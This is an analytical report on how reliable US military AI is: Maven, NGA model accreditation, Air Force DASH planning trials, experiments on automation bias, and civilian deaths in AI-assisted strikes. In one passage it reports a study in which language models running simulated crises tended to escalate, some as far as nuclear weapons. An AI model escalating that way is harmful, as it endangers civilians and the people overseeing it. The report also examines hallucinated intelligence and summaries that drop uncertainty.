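The NGA's main public step on reliability is Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM, which Whitworth announced as a pilot in August 2024. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that he connected it to positive identification, the requirement to be sure what a target is, and said that a mistake could mean "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". He hoped the pilot would eventually lead to common standards across the Department of Defense.

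NGA (2024) states that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures", which is narrower than testing accuracy. An assessor might therefore ask how developers chose their test images, whether they kept them apart from the training images and whether they tried the model in different conditions. The Air Force model might have failed on the last question. A developer could follow sound procedures and still accurately report that its model finds only 60% of launchers. The NGA hasn't published a minimum precision or recall that a model must reach.

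By May 2025, the agency had accredited two models, according to Whitworth: one that Maven uses and one that another intelligence organisation developed. Maven runs several models, so the NGA had not necessarily accredited every model that produces the boxes in MSS. A year later, SpaceNews reported that the agency was inviting companies to put their computer-vision models through a 90-day accreditation process. Accreditation could help companies win contracts, which gives them a reason to take part but also puts pressure on the NGA to keep the process quick.

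Ninety days may be hard to reconcile with how fast models change. In the speech that announced the two accreditations, Whitworth praised GAMBLER, a tool that lets troops create a new model in the field within hours or days instead of months. He also wanted accreditation to be swift and to support decentralised innovation. It is unclear from public descriptions of the scheme whether a model made in the field needs accreditation, or whether a model keeps its accreditation after retraining. If accreditation covers only the original version, the model in use could be quite different from the one the assessors examined.

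### Which figures are secret?

For Maven's current detectors, the government keeps all of these out of public view:

- precision and recall for each type of object and each sensor
- the number of false alarms per image or per square kilometre
- the minimum scores that commands use
- how well the scores are calibrated in the field
- results in snow, under camouflage and against decoys
- the test images, and how closely they resemble the places where US forces fight.

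Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. An enemy who learned that a detector rarely finds launchers under a certain kind of net would use that net. Secrecy is harder to justify for broader figures, such as the overall share of accepted detections that later proved wrong, because publishing them would do little to help an enemy hide a launcher.

Secrecy also makes favourable claims impossible to check. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution against definitive statements about what these systems can do because outside researchers can't verify the accounts. Their caution applies both to critics who quote 25% or 60% as if it described today's Maven and to the NGA when it compares its models with human analysts. Members of Congress may have seen better numbers in closed session, but the public record doesn't show whether they asked for precision and recall or received another figure for speed.

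## How reliable are recommended plans and machine-written intelligence?

A recommended plan is harder to grade than a detector's label. If a detector labels a truck a launcher, someone can check the label later by inspecting the truck. But whether to hit the truck with rockets now or wait for a jet depends on what most concerns the commander. A commander who expects the launcher to fire within minutes would want the rockets, while one worried about a nearby clinic would want the jet, because its pilot can still call off the strike.

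The best weapon also depends on what the commander wants to achieve. In *Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown's CSET, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note that the choice of weapon for a building depends on whether the aim is to close it temporarily, close it permanently or destroy its contents. The law also requires a judgement about how much civilian harm the military gain can justify, and two competent lawyers may disagree.

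Other plans fail because the data is incomplete. In an example from the CSET report, a target needs four cruise missiles, and a squadron has two pilots and two aircraft free, each aircraft able to carry two missiles. The plan looks complete, but the software can't check whether the pilots are allowed to fire that missile unless someone has entered their qualifications.

The result of a strike doesn't show whether the recommended plan was the best one available. If rockets destroy a launcher, for example, nobody learns what would have happened if a jet had attacked it instead. Testers therefore tend to ask whether a plan could work, which is a lower standard.

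### Software against planning staffs

In late 2023, US Central Command tested an AI recommendation engine in exercises. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that people were often better than the software at choosing a weapon and deciding which targets to hit first, but she gave no numbers. By 2026, according to Klare, senior officials were saying that Maven had helped choose weapons in the war with Iran. The software has probably improved, but "helped choose" could also describe a staff that overrules many of its proposals, and Central Command hasn't published a repeat of the 2023 comparison.

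The most detailed public figures come from a series of Air Force trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week trial, software developers work beside battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for each of the trials below.

| | DASH-2, summer 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
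|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon and aircraft to a target | Propose a full response to a military problem |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Options produced | 10 by software, 3 by people | Not published |
| Workable options from software | Accuracy "on par" with people | 97% for the best tool |
| Workable options from people | Not published | 48% |

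The DASH-2 times and option counts come from a Space Force general's interview in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold gain, but *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the trials, has spoken of recommendations arriving 16 times faster. The figures may describe different tools or problems. The software was clearly much faster, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

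The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each option would need two and a half hours to read those for one problem, so in practice the officer would look at the top few. Collins reports that the software ranked its options by the situation and the commander's intent. The quality of that ranking therefore matters more than the number of options, and the Air Force hasn't published a measure of ranking quality.

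Some of the DASH-2 options were unworkable. The general said the software might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor's view. He thought two weeks had been too short to build in the necessary checks.

### What does 97% mean?

DASH-3 posed wider problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a drifting Navy vessel. The 97% and 48% figures, from Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, are the shares of options that graders judged "viable and tactically valid". Henley doesn't explain who the graders were or what criteria they used.

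Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The 48% probably reflects the difficulty of the test more than the usual standard of Air Force planning.

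People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. Software's better recall should also help in a war, when staff must absorb unfamiliar information quickly. But the company that scored 97% had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. In a working headquarters, someone would have to keep doing this as the information changed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data needed for air planning and ammunition resupply sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, and that the Army's supply reports are known for being incomplete and inaccurate.

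The 97% is also the best tool's score, and the Air Force hasn't published the others. The top score in a comparison tends to overstate a tool's true performance, because luck affects the ranking. The number of graded options is unknown too. If there were 30 and 29 were workable, the score would be 97%, but the tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%.

The DASH simulations couldn't fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. The high score in DASH-3 therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed the fault with infrared weapons and cloud.

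These percentages compare software alone with people alone, but in decision support people also use the software. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a foundation to build on. A more useful score would measure the plans after officers had corrected them and include the time the corrections took. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

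The Air Force held a larger trial, MASH, in May 2026. It combined tools from earlier DASH events and tested them on problems that crossed air, space, sea, ground and cyber operations (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). In July, Ohlund said that analysis was continuing but that early trends showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). At another 2026 event, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and data on workload were collected. None of these accounts gives the share of options that were workable, so the best public figure for quality is now more than a year old.

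### Faults of language models

A conventional scheduling program can produce a bad plan, but it won't invent an aircraft. A language model might invent one, because it produces likely text whether or not a record supports it. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, during DASH-3. That is encouraging, but the Air Force hasn't said which tools used language models or how many outputs the organisers checked. As a rule of thumb, if checkers find no errors in *n* independent outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 outputs.

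DASH-3 also gave the software a small set of documents that people had checked, which is a well-known way to reduce fabricated answers. Intelligence files are messier. If an officer asks when the launcher in the valley last moved and the records don't include the time, a model might answer "04:00" because other launchers in the file moved then.

The officer can catch this fairly easily if the model has to cite a report for each statement. It is harder to catch a claim that cites a real report which doesn't support it, such as a claim about a launcher citing a report that mentions only a truck moving at 04:00. A sample prompt in a military publication, DVIDS (2026), instructs the model to cite its sources explicitly and to stop and ask when information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. These rules are sensible, but a model may not follow them every time, and someone still has to read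 the cited reports.

A summary can be wrong because it omits uncertainty, even if it invents no facts. Suppose ten reports each describe a "probable launcher", and each has a 70% chance of being right. A summary that says "ten launchers" has dropped the word "probable". The expected number of launchers is seven, and if the reports are independent, the chance that all ten are real is about 3%. This kind of omission is more likely when a commander asks for two sentences instead of ten pages.

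The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "Which road will the launchers take?" assumes that there are launchers and that they will move, while "Is there any evidence that the launchers will move?" allows the answer to be no. The sample prompt's request for the enemy's most likely course of action could lead a model to pick one even if the evidence supports two about equally. Staff can ask the same question in several ways and treat different answers as a warning. They can learn less from matching answers, because the model may repeat the same mistake each time.

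These errors become more serious when one automated step feeds the next. If a model turns "probable launcher" into "launcher" and a second program plans a strike from that summary, the second program has no record that the identification was uncertain. Small error rates also compound. If software carried out all 13 of the Air Force's planning steps, and each was right 97% of the time independently of the others, only about 67% of plans would be error-free. People would catch some of the flawed plans, but Katrina Manson has warned that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding, according to GZERO Media (2026).

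### How much have outsiders tested?

CSET's *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) was an early attempt to set out what commanders should know about these models' limits before relying on them. In its July 2026 report, CSET is more enthusiastic about new uses but still lists invented output and drifting context among the ways AI can fail. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that there are generally no tools yet to detect such failures automatically, and that even a classifier's confidence estimates are often dubious.

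One proposal would give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of a document that allies may read. Scheduling software like that used by parcel companies would assign aircraft to targets, a task that now takes 12 to 18 hours. The estimated time with software is minutes, plus a few hours for review. This is a sensible division of work, because a program can check a schedule against fuel, distance and aircraft numbers. But a parcel company learns by evening which deliveries failed, whereas an air staff may never learn that a different plan would have worked better. Even in a narrow job, a language model that removes a sentence to protect a source could also remove the reason for doubting the report.

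The Pentagon hasn't published an error rate for Maven's language models, and the best-known experiment on language models and military decisions doesn't provide one for tasks such as summarising 200 intelligence reports, because it tested strategic choices. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford and her colleagues put five models in charge of fictional international crises, and almost all tended to escalate, in some cases to nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), which reprints a Politico article, names the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. Developers have since released far more capable ones. The foreword to an August 2026 Army study, *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), still describes the central challenge as working out when commanders should trust machine-supported conclusions.

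### "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence

In June 2025, Whitworth, who then led the NGA, said the agency had begun putting a standard label on intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". Some later accounts described this as a plan to start sending such intelligence to commanders by June 2026. That deadline seems to come from a misreading of a September 2025 Politico article, which said Whitworth had made the announcement "in June".

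According to Whitworth, the practice had already started. Freedberg (2025), who reported the speech, wrote that these products were circulating at the highest levels of the US government. Software fills in the label, which shows whether software analysed the image or distributed the result. The NGA declined to release a picture of the label or its full wording, and Freedberg doesn't give the number of products or their error rate.

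The announcement covered intelligence from imagery and maps, and didn't necessarily involve a language model. A detector could mark ships in a harbour, and ordinary software could put the count into a template and send it out. The Politico article separately quoted a contractor who expected Maven to take on newer language models that could judge whether a tank platoon was trying to outflank someone and recommend countermoves. Readers could easily confuse the announcement with the contractor's expectation, and counting ships needs very different tests from assessing an enemy's intentions.

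It is unclear how far the practice has spread. In April testimony to Congress, Whitworth's successor, Bredenkamp (2026), describes analysts using computer vision but doesn't mention products made without human involvement. Whitworth also said that for targeting, warning and safe navigation, a human may need to double-check the model. This suggests that he didn't intend fully automatic products to be used for targeting without a human check.

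The label is useful because it gives a commander a reason to ask questions. However, it describes only how a product was made and doesn't show how often such products are wrong. The label could also get lost when an officer copies the ship count into a briefing or a language model includes it in a summary, and the next reader may not know that nobody checked the count.

### Why a new model means new tests

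After the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven with other companies' models. A replacement may score higher than Claude on general tests and still make the workflow worse, because the prompts, software and staff habits were developed around Claude.

Suppose the old model makes errors in 5% of its summaries, and staff catch 80% of those errors. One summary in a hundred then reaches the commander with an error. A new model makes errors in only 4% of its summaries, but it writes so smoothly that staff catch just half of them. Two summaries in a hundred now reach the commander with an error, even though the new model is more accurate.

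Software that processes the model's output can fail in a similar way. If a program holds any report containing the word "possible" for an analyst to check, and the new model tends to use "suspected" instead, those reports will go through unchecked. A test of the model alone would miss this, since both words are acceptable English.

In DASH-2, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the U.S. Air Force. That was an estimate, so the developers would still need to test the changed tool on new problems. A change made for another reason could also lower the share by 20 points.

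A proper retest would run the old and new models on the same saved cases, including some with missing or contradictory reports, and would vary the wording of the questions. Testers would then grade the version of each answer that reaches the commander after software and staff have handled it. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a government-owned Air Force program that runs competing companies' tools in one test environment, which could make retests cheaper.

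Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call for continuous testing and for retraining both people and algorithms. Each new use adds to this work, because a model that summarises intelligence well may still be poor at the supply and budget tasks Croxton describes. The Pentagon hasn't published a comparison of Claude and its replacements on any of Maven's tasks.

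## How well can a human reviewer catch the system's errors?

The Pentagon hasn't published how many of Maven's wrong nominations its reviewers catch. The closest public evidence comes from experiments with military cadets, students and members of the public. In some, people almost entirely ignored the machine's labels, while in others they usually changed their minds when it disagreed with them. The difference seems to depend a good deal on whether people could check the answer for themselves.

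### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a detector has labelled a fuel tanker as a missile launcher. To correct the mistake, an analyst needs evidence that doesn't come from the detector, enough time to study it, and the authority to overrule the detector. The analyst must also be able to tell a tanker from a launcher and know when the detector tends to fail.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar conditions for human oversight in general. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They also recommend several layers of oversight, with some people checking single outputs and others watching for patterns over weeks. For example, someone who compares a month of rejected detections could notice that the detector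 has mislabelled every tanker in the valley, which would be hard for an analyst who sees one truck at a time to spot.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. This is partly right. If the software doesn't show which sensor produced a report, a reviewer can't fix that during a shift. But a commander can add reviewers, slow the pace or tell analysts to hold doubtful targets without changing the software.

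Researchers divide errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, for example by approving a strike on the tanker. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a real launcher that has no box around it.

A person who approves or refuses nominations can avoid mainly errors of commission, because the launchers that the detector missed never come up for approval.

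### The West Point experiment

The most relevant test so far is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These 702 were among the 9,000 adults in nine countries tested for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

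Participants in both groups looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

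The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592). The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public.

The study also gives adjusted estimates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are about twice as high mainly because they use a different denominator. The lower figures are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The higher ones are based only on the 870 trials with wrong advice that entered the statistical model. About half of all advice was wrong, so doubling the lower figures roughly corrects for the different denominator and gives 7.8% and 18.0%, close to the adjusted estimates. The remaining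 gap comes from the model's adjustments for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The higher figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the software is wrong.

The 45% also needs care, because it doesn't establish that people threw away almost half of the good advice they received. The study counts participants as rejecting correct advice if they didn't switch their answer after receiving it. But the trial totals are about what one would expect if the count covered every easier round with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer when the AI agreed would count as rejecting the advice. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so this could describe most of the 229 cases. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate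 distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

### From automation bias to a catch rate

Reviewers can also miss an error without automation bias, because they would have made the same mistake. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers. Assuming both groups did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, their results when the AI was wrong would have looked roughly like this.

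| When the AI's advice was wrong | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Already wrong before the advice | 23% | 48% |
| Right at first, then switched to the AI's answer | 8% | 18% |
| Right at the end | 69% | 34% |

On this estimate, cadets would have caught about two-thirds of the AI's errors and the public about one-third. The cadets would have missed nearly three times as many errors through their own mistakes at the task as through the AI's influence. Their true catch rate was probably somewhat lower, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Still, the estimate suggests that teaching analysts to recognise tankers could matter more than warning them about automation bias.

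The table also makes the public's behaviour look more reasonable, because someone who is guessing has little to lose by following advice from a system that was supposedly tested extensively.

It is unclear why the cadets were less easily misled. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but say they can't prove it. In their model, neither a person's AI background nor their practice score significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. Cadets were more sceptical than the public about whether AI is generally more accurate than people. They also switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the public. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible, but it helps only if what officers hear about the testing is true.

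There are several reasons not to apply these catch rates to Maven. The participants were cadets rather than working targeteers, and they volunteered for a survey that typically took 12 minutes, with nobody's life at stake. The public took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot than in 2025, when the cadets took it. The experiment didn't test omission. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven may see the detector's box before forming any view of the truck.

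The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any useful system should be. This does not necessarily make the test too harsh, because more reliable software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate detector could therefore let just as many errors through, as with the hypothetical replacement for Claude.

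### Why do other experiments disagree?

People were much easier to sway in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, played a simple drone-warfare simulation. They saw eight overhead images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After they answered, a robot gave a randomly generated opinion. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

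When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% of the time online. In those cases their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's appearance had little effect. Participants reversed 65.1% of the time even with a plain machine that only displayed its answer in a text box. This is relevant because military software also displays its answers on a screen.

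These figures probably overstate what would happen in a targeting cell. Participants couldn't look at the material again, never learned which answers had been right, and averaged only about 55% confidence in their first answer. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing an uncertain answer on the advice of someone who seems more capable isn't foolish, although here it made people less accurate. The researchers say the task didn't resemble real military procedures, but an officer who reads a two-sentence summary of 200 reports and has no time to open any of them is in a fairly similar position to the participants.

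An Australian experiment found almost the opposite. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds and asked them whether to shoot the person in each clip, who might be carrying a rifle or a camera, for example. Some clips had labels that imitated an AI detector's, and some of these were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

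A reviewer who ignores the system's labels can't be misled by them, but also loses the benefit when they are right. In one set of clips, cadets were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle, and correct labels didn't significantly help.

The researchers suggest that the Australian cadets may have ignored the labels because they had heard in advance that some could be wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robot in the drone simulation also told people it could make mistakes, and they still deferred to it. A more likely reason is that the cadets could watch the person in the video themselves. This would also fit the West Point result, since those cadets had a picture and a guide to check it against. If so, a Maven analyst may judge fairly independently with clear video of a truck, but much less so with a grainy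 radar image or a paragraph of text.

### Does training or scepticism help?

Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, which supplied the public sample for the West Point study, suggests that people who know a little about AI may be more easily swayed by its advice than people who know nothing about it. They scored each of their 9,000 participants on AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, and estimated how often people switched their answer after AI advice. The rate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% further up the scale, and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

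Switching isn't always a mistake, because the AI was sometimes right. The 16% also comes from few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey compared different people and didn't train anyone, so it can't show what a course would do. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with short introductory courses, because a new user who learns what the software can do, but not how it fails, might end up near the peak.

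When participants were told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, they switched their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI. In a chain of reviewers, a targeting officer may therefore treat the launcher label as an expert's judgement once an analyst has accepted it, even if the analyst only glanced at the box.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, asked senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust a series of hypothetical AI systems. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports average trust of 0.70 out of 1 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was also higher for systems that kept some human control (0.68) than for fully autonomous ones (0.59).

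Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the researcher's own summary of the study, reports that nearly 100 senior officers gave usable responses and that they don't represent the US military as a whole. In a follow-up survey, nearly 500 officer cadets at universities across the country were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate AI, especially if it contributed a great deal to the mission. These cadets will do much of the reviewing in the next few years.

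Officers' stated trust in AI may not predict how they behave. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve the use of AI they don't trust. People's own accounts of how they used advice are also weak evidence, because people who defer to a machine often won't realise it or won't say so. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, relied on such accounts when it found that nobody who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly. Neither kind of study measures how many errors an officer would catch.

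### The Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both killed people. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. The US Navy's investigation differs slightly, finding that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. So the crew may have misread correct data as well as rejecting it.

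During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and aircraft. Human errors added to these faults, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

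A rule telling crews to trust the system more might have saved the airliner, but would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. A general warning against automation bias has the same problem in reverse. Crews need to know which outputs are reliable and in what conditions, and that requires test results rather than an attitude. (Both were also air-defence systems, whose crews had very little time. Most of Maven's users are further from danger, so their own time pressure comes more from their headquarters or from targets that may move.)

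The Army was partly responsible for the Patriot crews' habits. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and concludes that organisations can use similar technology very differently. Their training, doctrine and procedures can build in automation bias or reduce it, though accidents remain possible either way. There is therefore probably no single rate at which reviewers catch MSS errors, and two headquarters with identical software could let through very different numbers of them.

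### What happens at 80 decisions an hour?

A senior targeting officer said he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which would cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 45. Even if reviewers are just as careful at the faster pace, the number of errors grows with the number of nominations. This example assumes that 10% of nominations are wrong and that reviewers approve all the correct ones.

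| Nominations | Seconds on each | Hours of review | Errors caught | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 33 | 50% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 120 | 167 | 50% | 250 |
| 5,000 | 45 | 63 | 50% | 250 |
| 5,000 | 45 | 63 | 30% | 350 |

If reviewers catch half the errors, about 5% of approvals are wrong whether there are 1,000 nominations or 5,000. A commander who looks only at this percentage would miss the rise in wrong approvals from 50 to 250. Correct approvals also rise, from 900 to 4,500.

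The bottom row shows what might happen if the shorter time also lowers the catch rate. The drop to 30% is invented because no public experiment has measured how many errors targeting staff catch in 120 seconds and in 45 seconds. In the aircraft experiments, the rounds with a 7-second limit also hid more of the aircraft, so those rounds can't show the effect of time alone.

Staffing matters too. Reviewing 5,000 nominations takes nearly twice as many hours as reviewing 1,000, even at the faster pace. If a headquarters makes five times as many nominations with the same staff, each one gets 24 seconds of review instead of 120. The reported 20-second checks on Lavender's names in Gaza would be close to this. Not every nomination becomes a strike, and later reviewers may catch some of the wrong approvals, so the numbers in the table aren't estimates of wrongful strikes.

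### Does the time saved go into checking?

Supporters of these systems can fairly reply to this arithmetic that much of the old 120 seconds may have gone into finding data rather than thinking about it. Suppose an officer used to spend 100 seconds opening files and copying coordinates, and 20 seconds studying the target. If the software cuts that work to 5 seconds, a 45-second decision leaves 40 seconds for study, twice as long as before. Klare reports that Admiral Cooper made a similar case during the war with Iran, saying that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

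This could well be true for some targets, but the gain in speed doesn't show it. At 45 seconds each, 30 targets take 22.5 minutes. The officer could use the remaining 37.5 minutes of the hour to give every target another 75 seconds, or to spend much longer on a few doubtful ones. Supporters quote the figure of 80 targets an hour as proof of saved time, but an officer who decides on 80 targets has used the whole hour and spent all of the saved time on more targets.

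One user's account is also discouraging. According to GZERO Media, Katrina Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came to like the system and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one person's experience, and quick acceptance may be fine for an obvious tank in an open field. But if he couldn't see why the system had flagged an object, more time would have helped only if he had other evidence to check.

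Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that tools that reduce people's mental workload can also encourage them to hand over their judgement. An officer who no longer has to open six files might study the target more closely, or might stop looking for anything the summary leaves out.

No public study seems to have examined which of these happens. Finding out should be fairly easy, since software like MSS could record whether a reviewer opened the original image before accepting a detection, and how long they viewed it. If most reviewers never open it, giving them another minute per target won't make much difference.

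## Can civilian harm be traced to the software?

When a US strike kills civilians, the public can seldom find out what part software played. Arguments about such deaths also tend to run three questions together:

- Did staff use the software for the strike?
- Did its output contribute to the error?
- Would the error have happened without it?

Suppose a detector labels a fuel tanker as a launcher, and the label contributes to a missile strike that kills a family beside the tanker. If an analyst had already made the same mistake from the same video, the family would probably have died without the software too. Civilian deaths also don't necessarily mean that the software made an error, because civilians can die in a strike on a correctly identified target, as in the accounts from Gaza, or walk into view after the missile is launched.

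### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, US helicopters attacked a van carrying three men. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and their friend Barakat Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat said they were labourers driving home from an olive press.

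Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the programme. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) retells her account. According to Manson, most US surveillance was pointed at the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. If her reporting is right, US forces used Maven that night.

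Maven's output seems to have been correct, since there was a van. The dispute is over what people concluded about it. According to NPR reporting carried by Michigan Public (2023), General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us". Barakat said the shortest road home ran through the village and that he didn't know US troops were there. An earlier NPR report (Michigan Public, 2020) found that the military's account offered no evidence that the men were fighters. According to a formerly classified military document, explosions after the strike indicated weapons in the van, but Common Dreams calls this untrue. The military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review.

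This detection would count as a success in a test of Maven's precision. It still contributed to the attack, because by Manson's account nobody was watching the van until the software marked it. It is less clear whether the men would have been safe without Maven. The van was heading towards US forces with helicopters nearby, so someone might have spotted it a minute later and drawn the same conclusion with less time to think. It might also have driven past unnoticed. This case gives more reason than the others to think that a particular detection changed what happened, but if Barakat is right, the mistake was a human judgement about intent.

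### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In the US strikes of 2–3 February 2024, a missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing next to it. Schuyler Moore of Central Command said Maven had helped narrow the targets for that night's strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and in January 2025 wrote to al-Rawi's brother with condolences. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) argues that this appears to be the first time any military has acknowledged a civilian death in an AI-assisted strike.

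It is unclear whether AI was used in targeting this strike. A Central Command spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

Both statements could be true if investigators never looked for AI's role, since they would then find no indication of it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says that none of them examined the technology behind the choice of target.

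Airwars also assumes slightly too much, because Moore's quoted remarks don't establish that Maven contributed to all 85 targets. If it helped with half of them, and we knew nothing else about the strike, there would be about a 50% chance that al-Rawi's death followed from a target Maven helped with.

Proof that staff had used Maven would still leave the other questions open. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), al-Rawi stepped outside after hearing noise overhead and died within seconds. If so, he wasn't in any image a detector had processed when staff chose the target, and any label on the car may have been right. The decision to hit a car on a residential street would then matter more than the label. But the military hasn't explained what or whom it was aiming at, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone misidentified anything.

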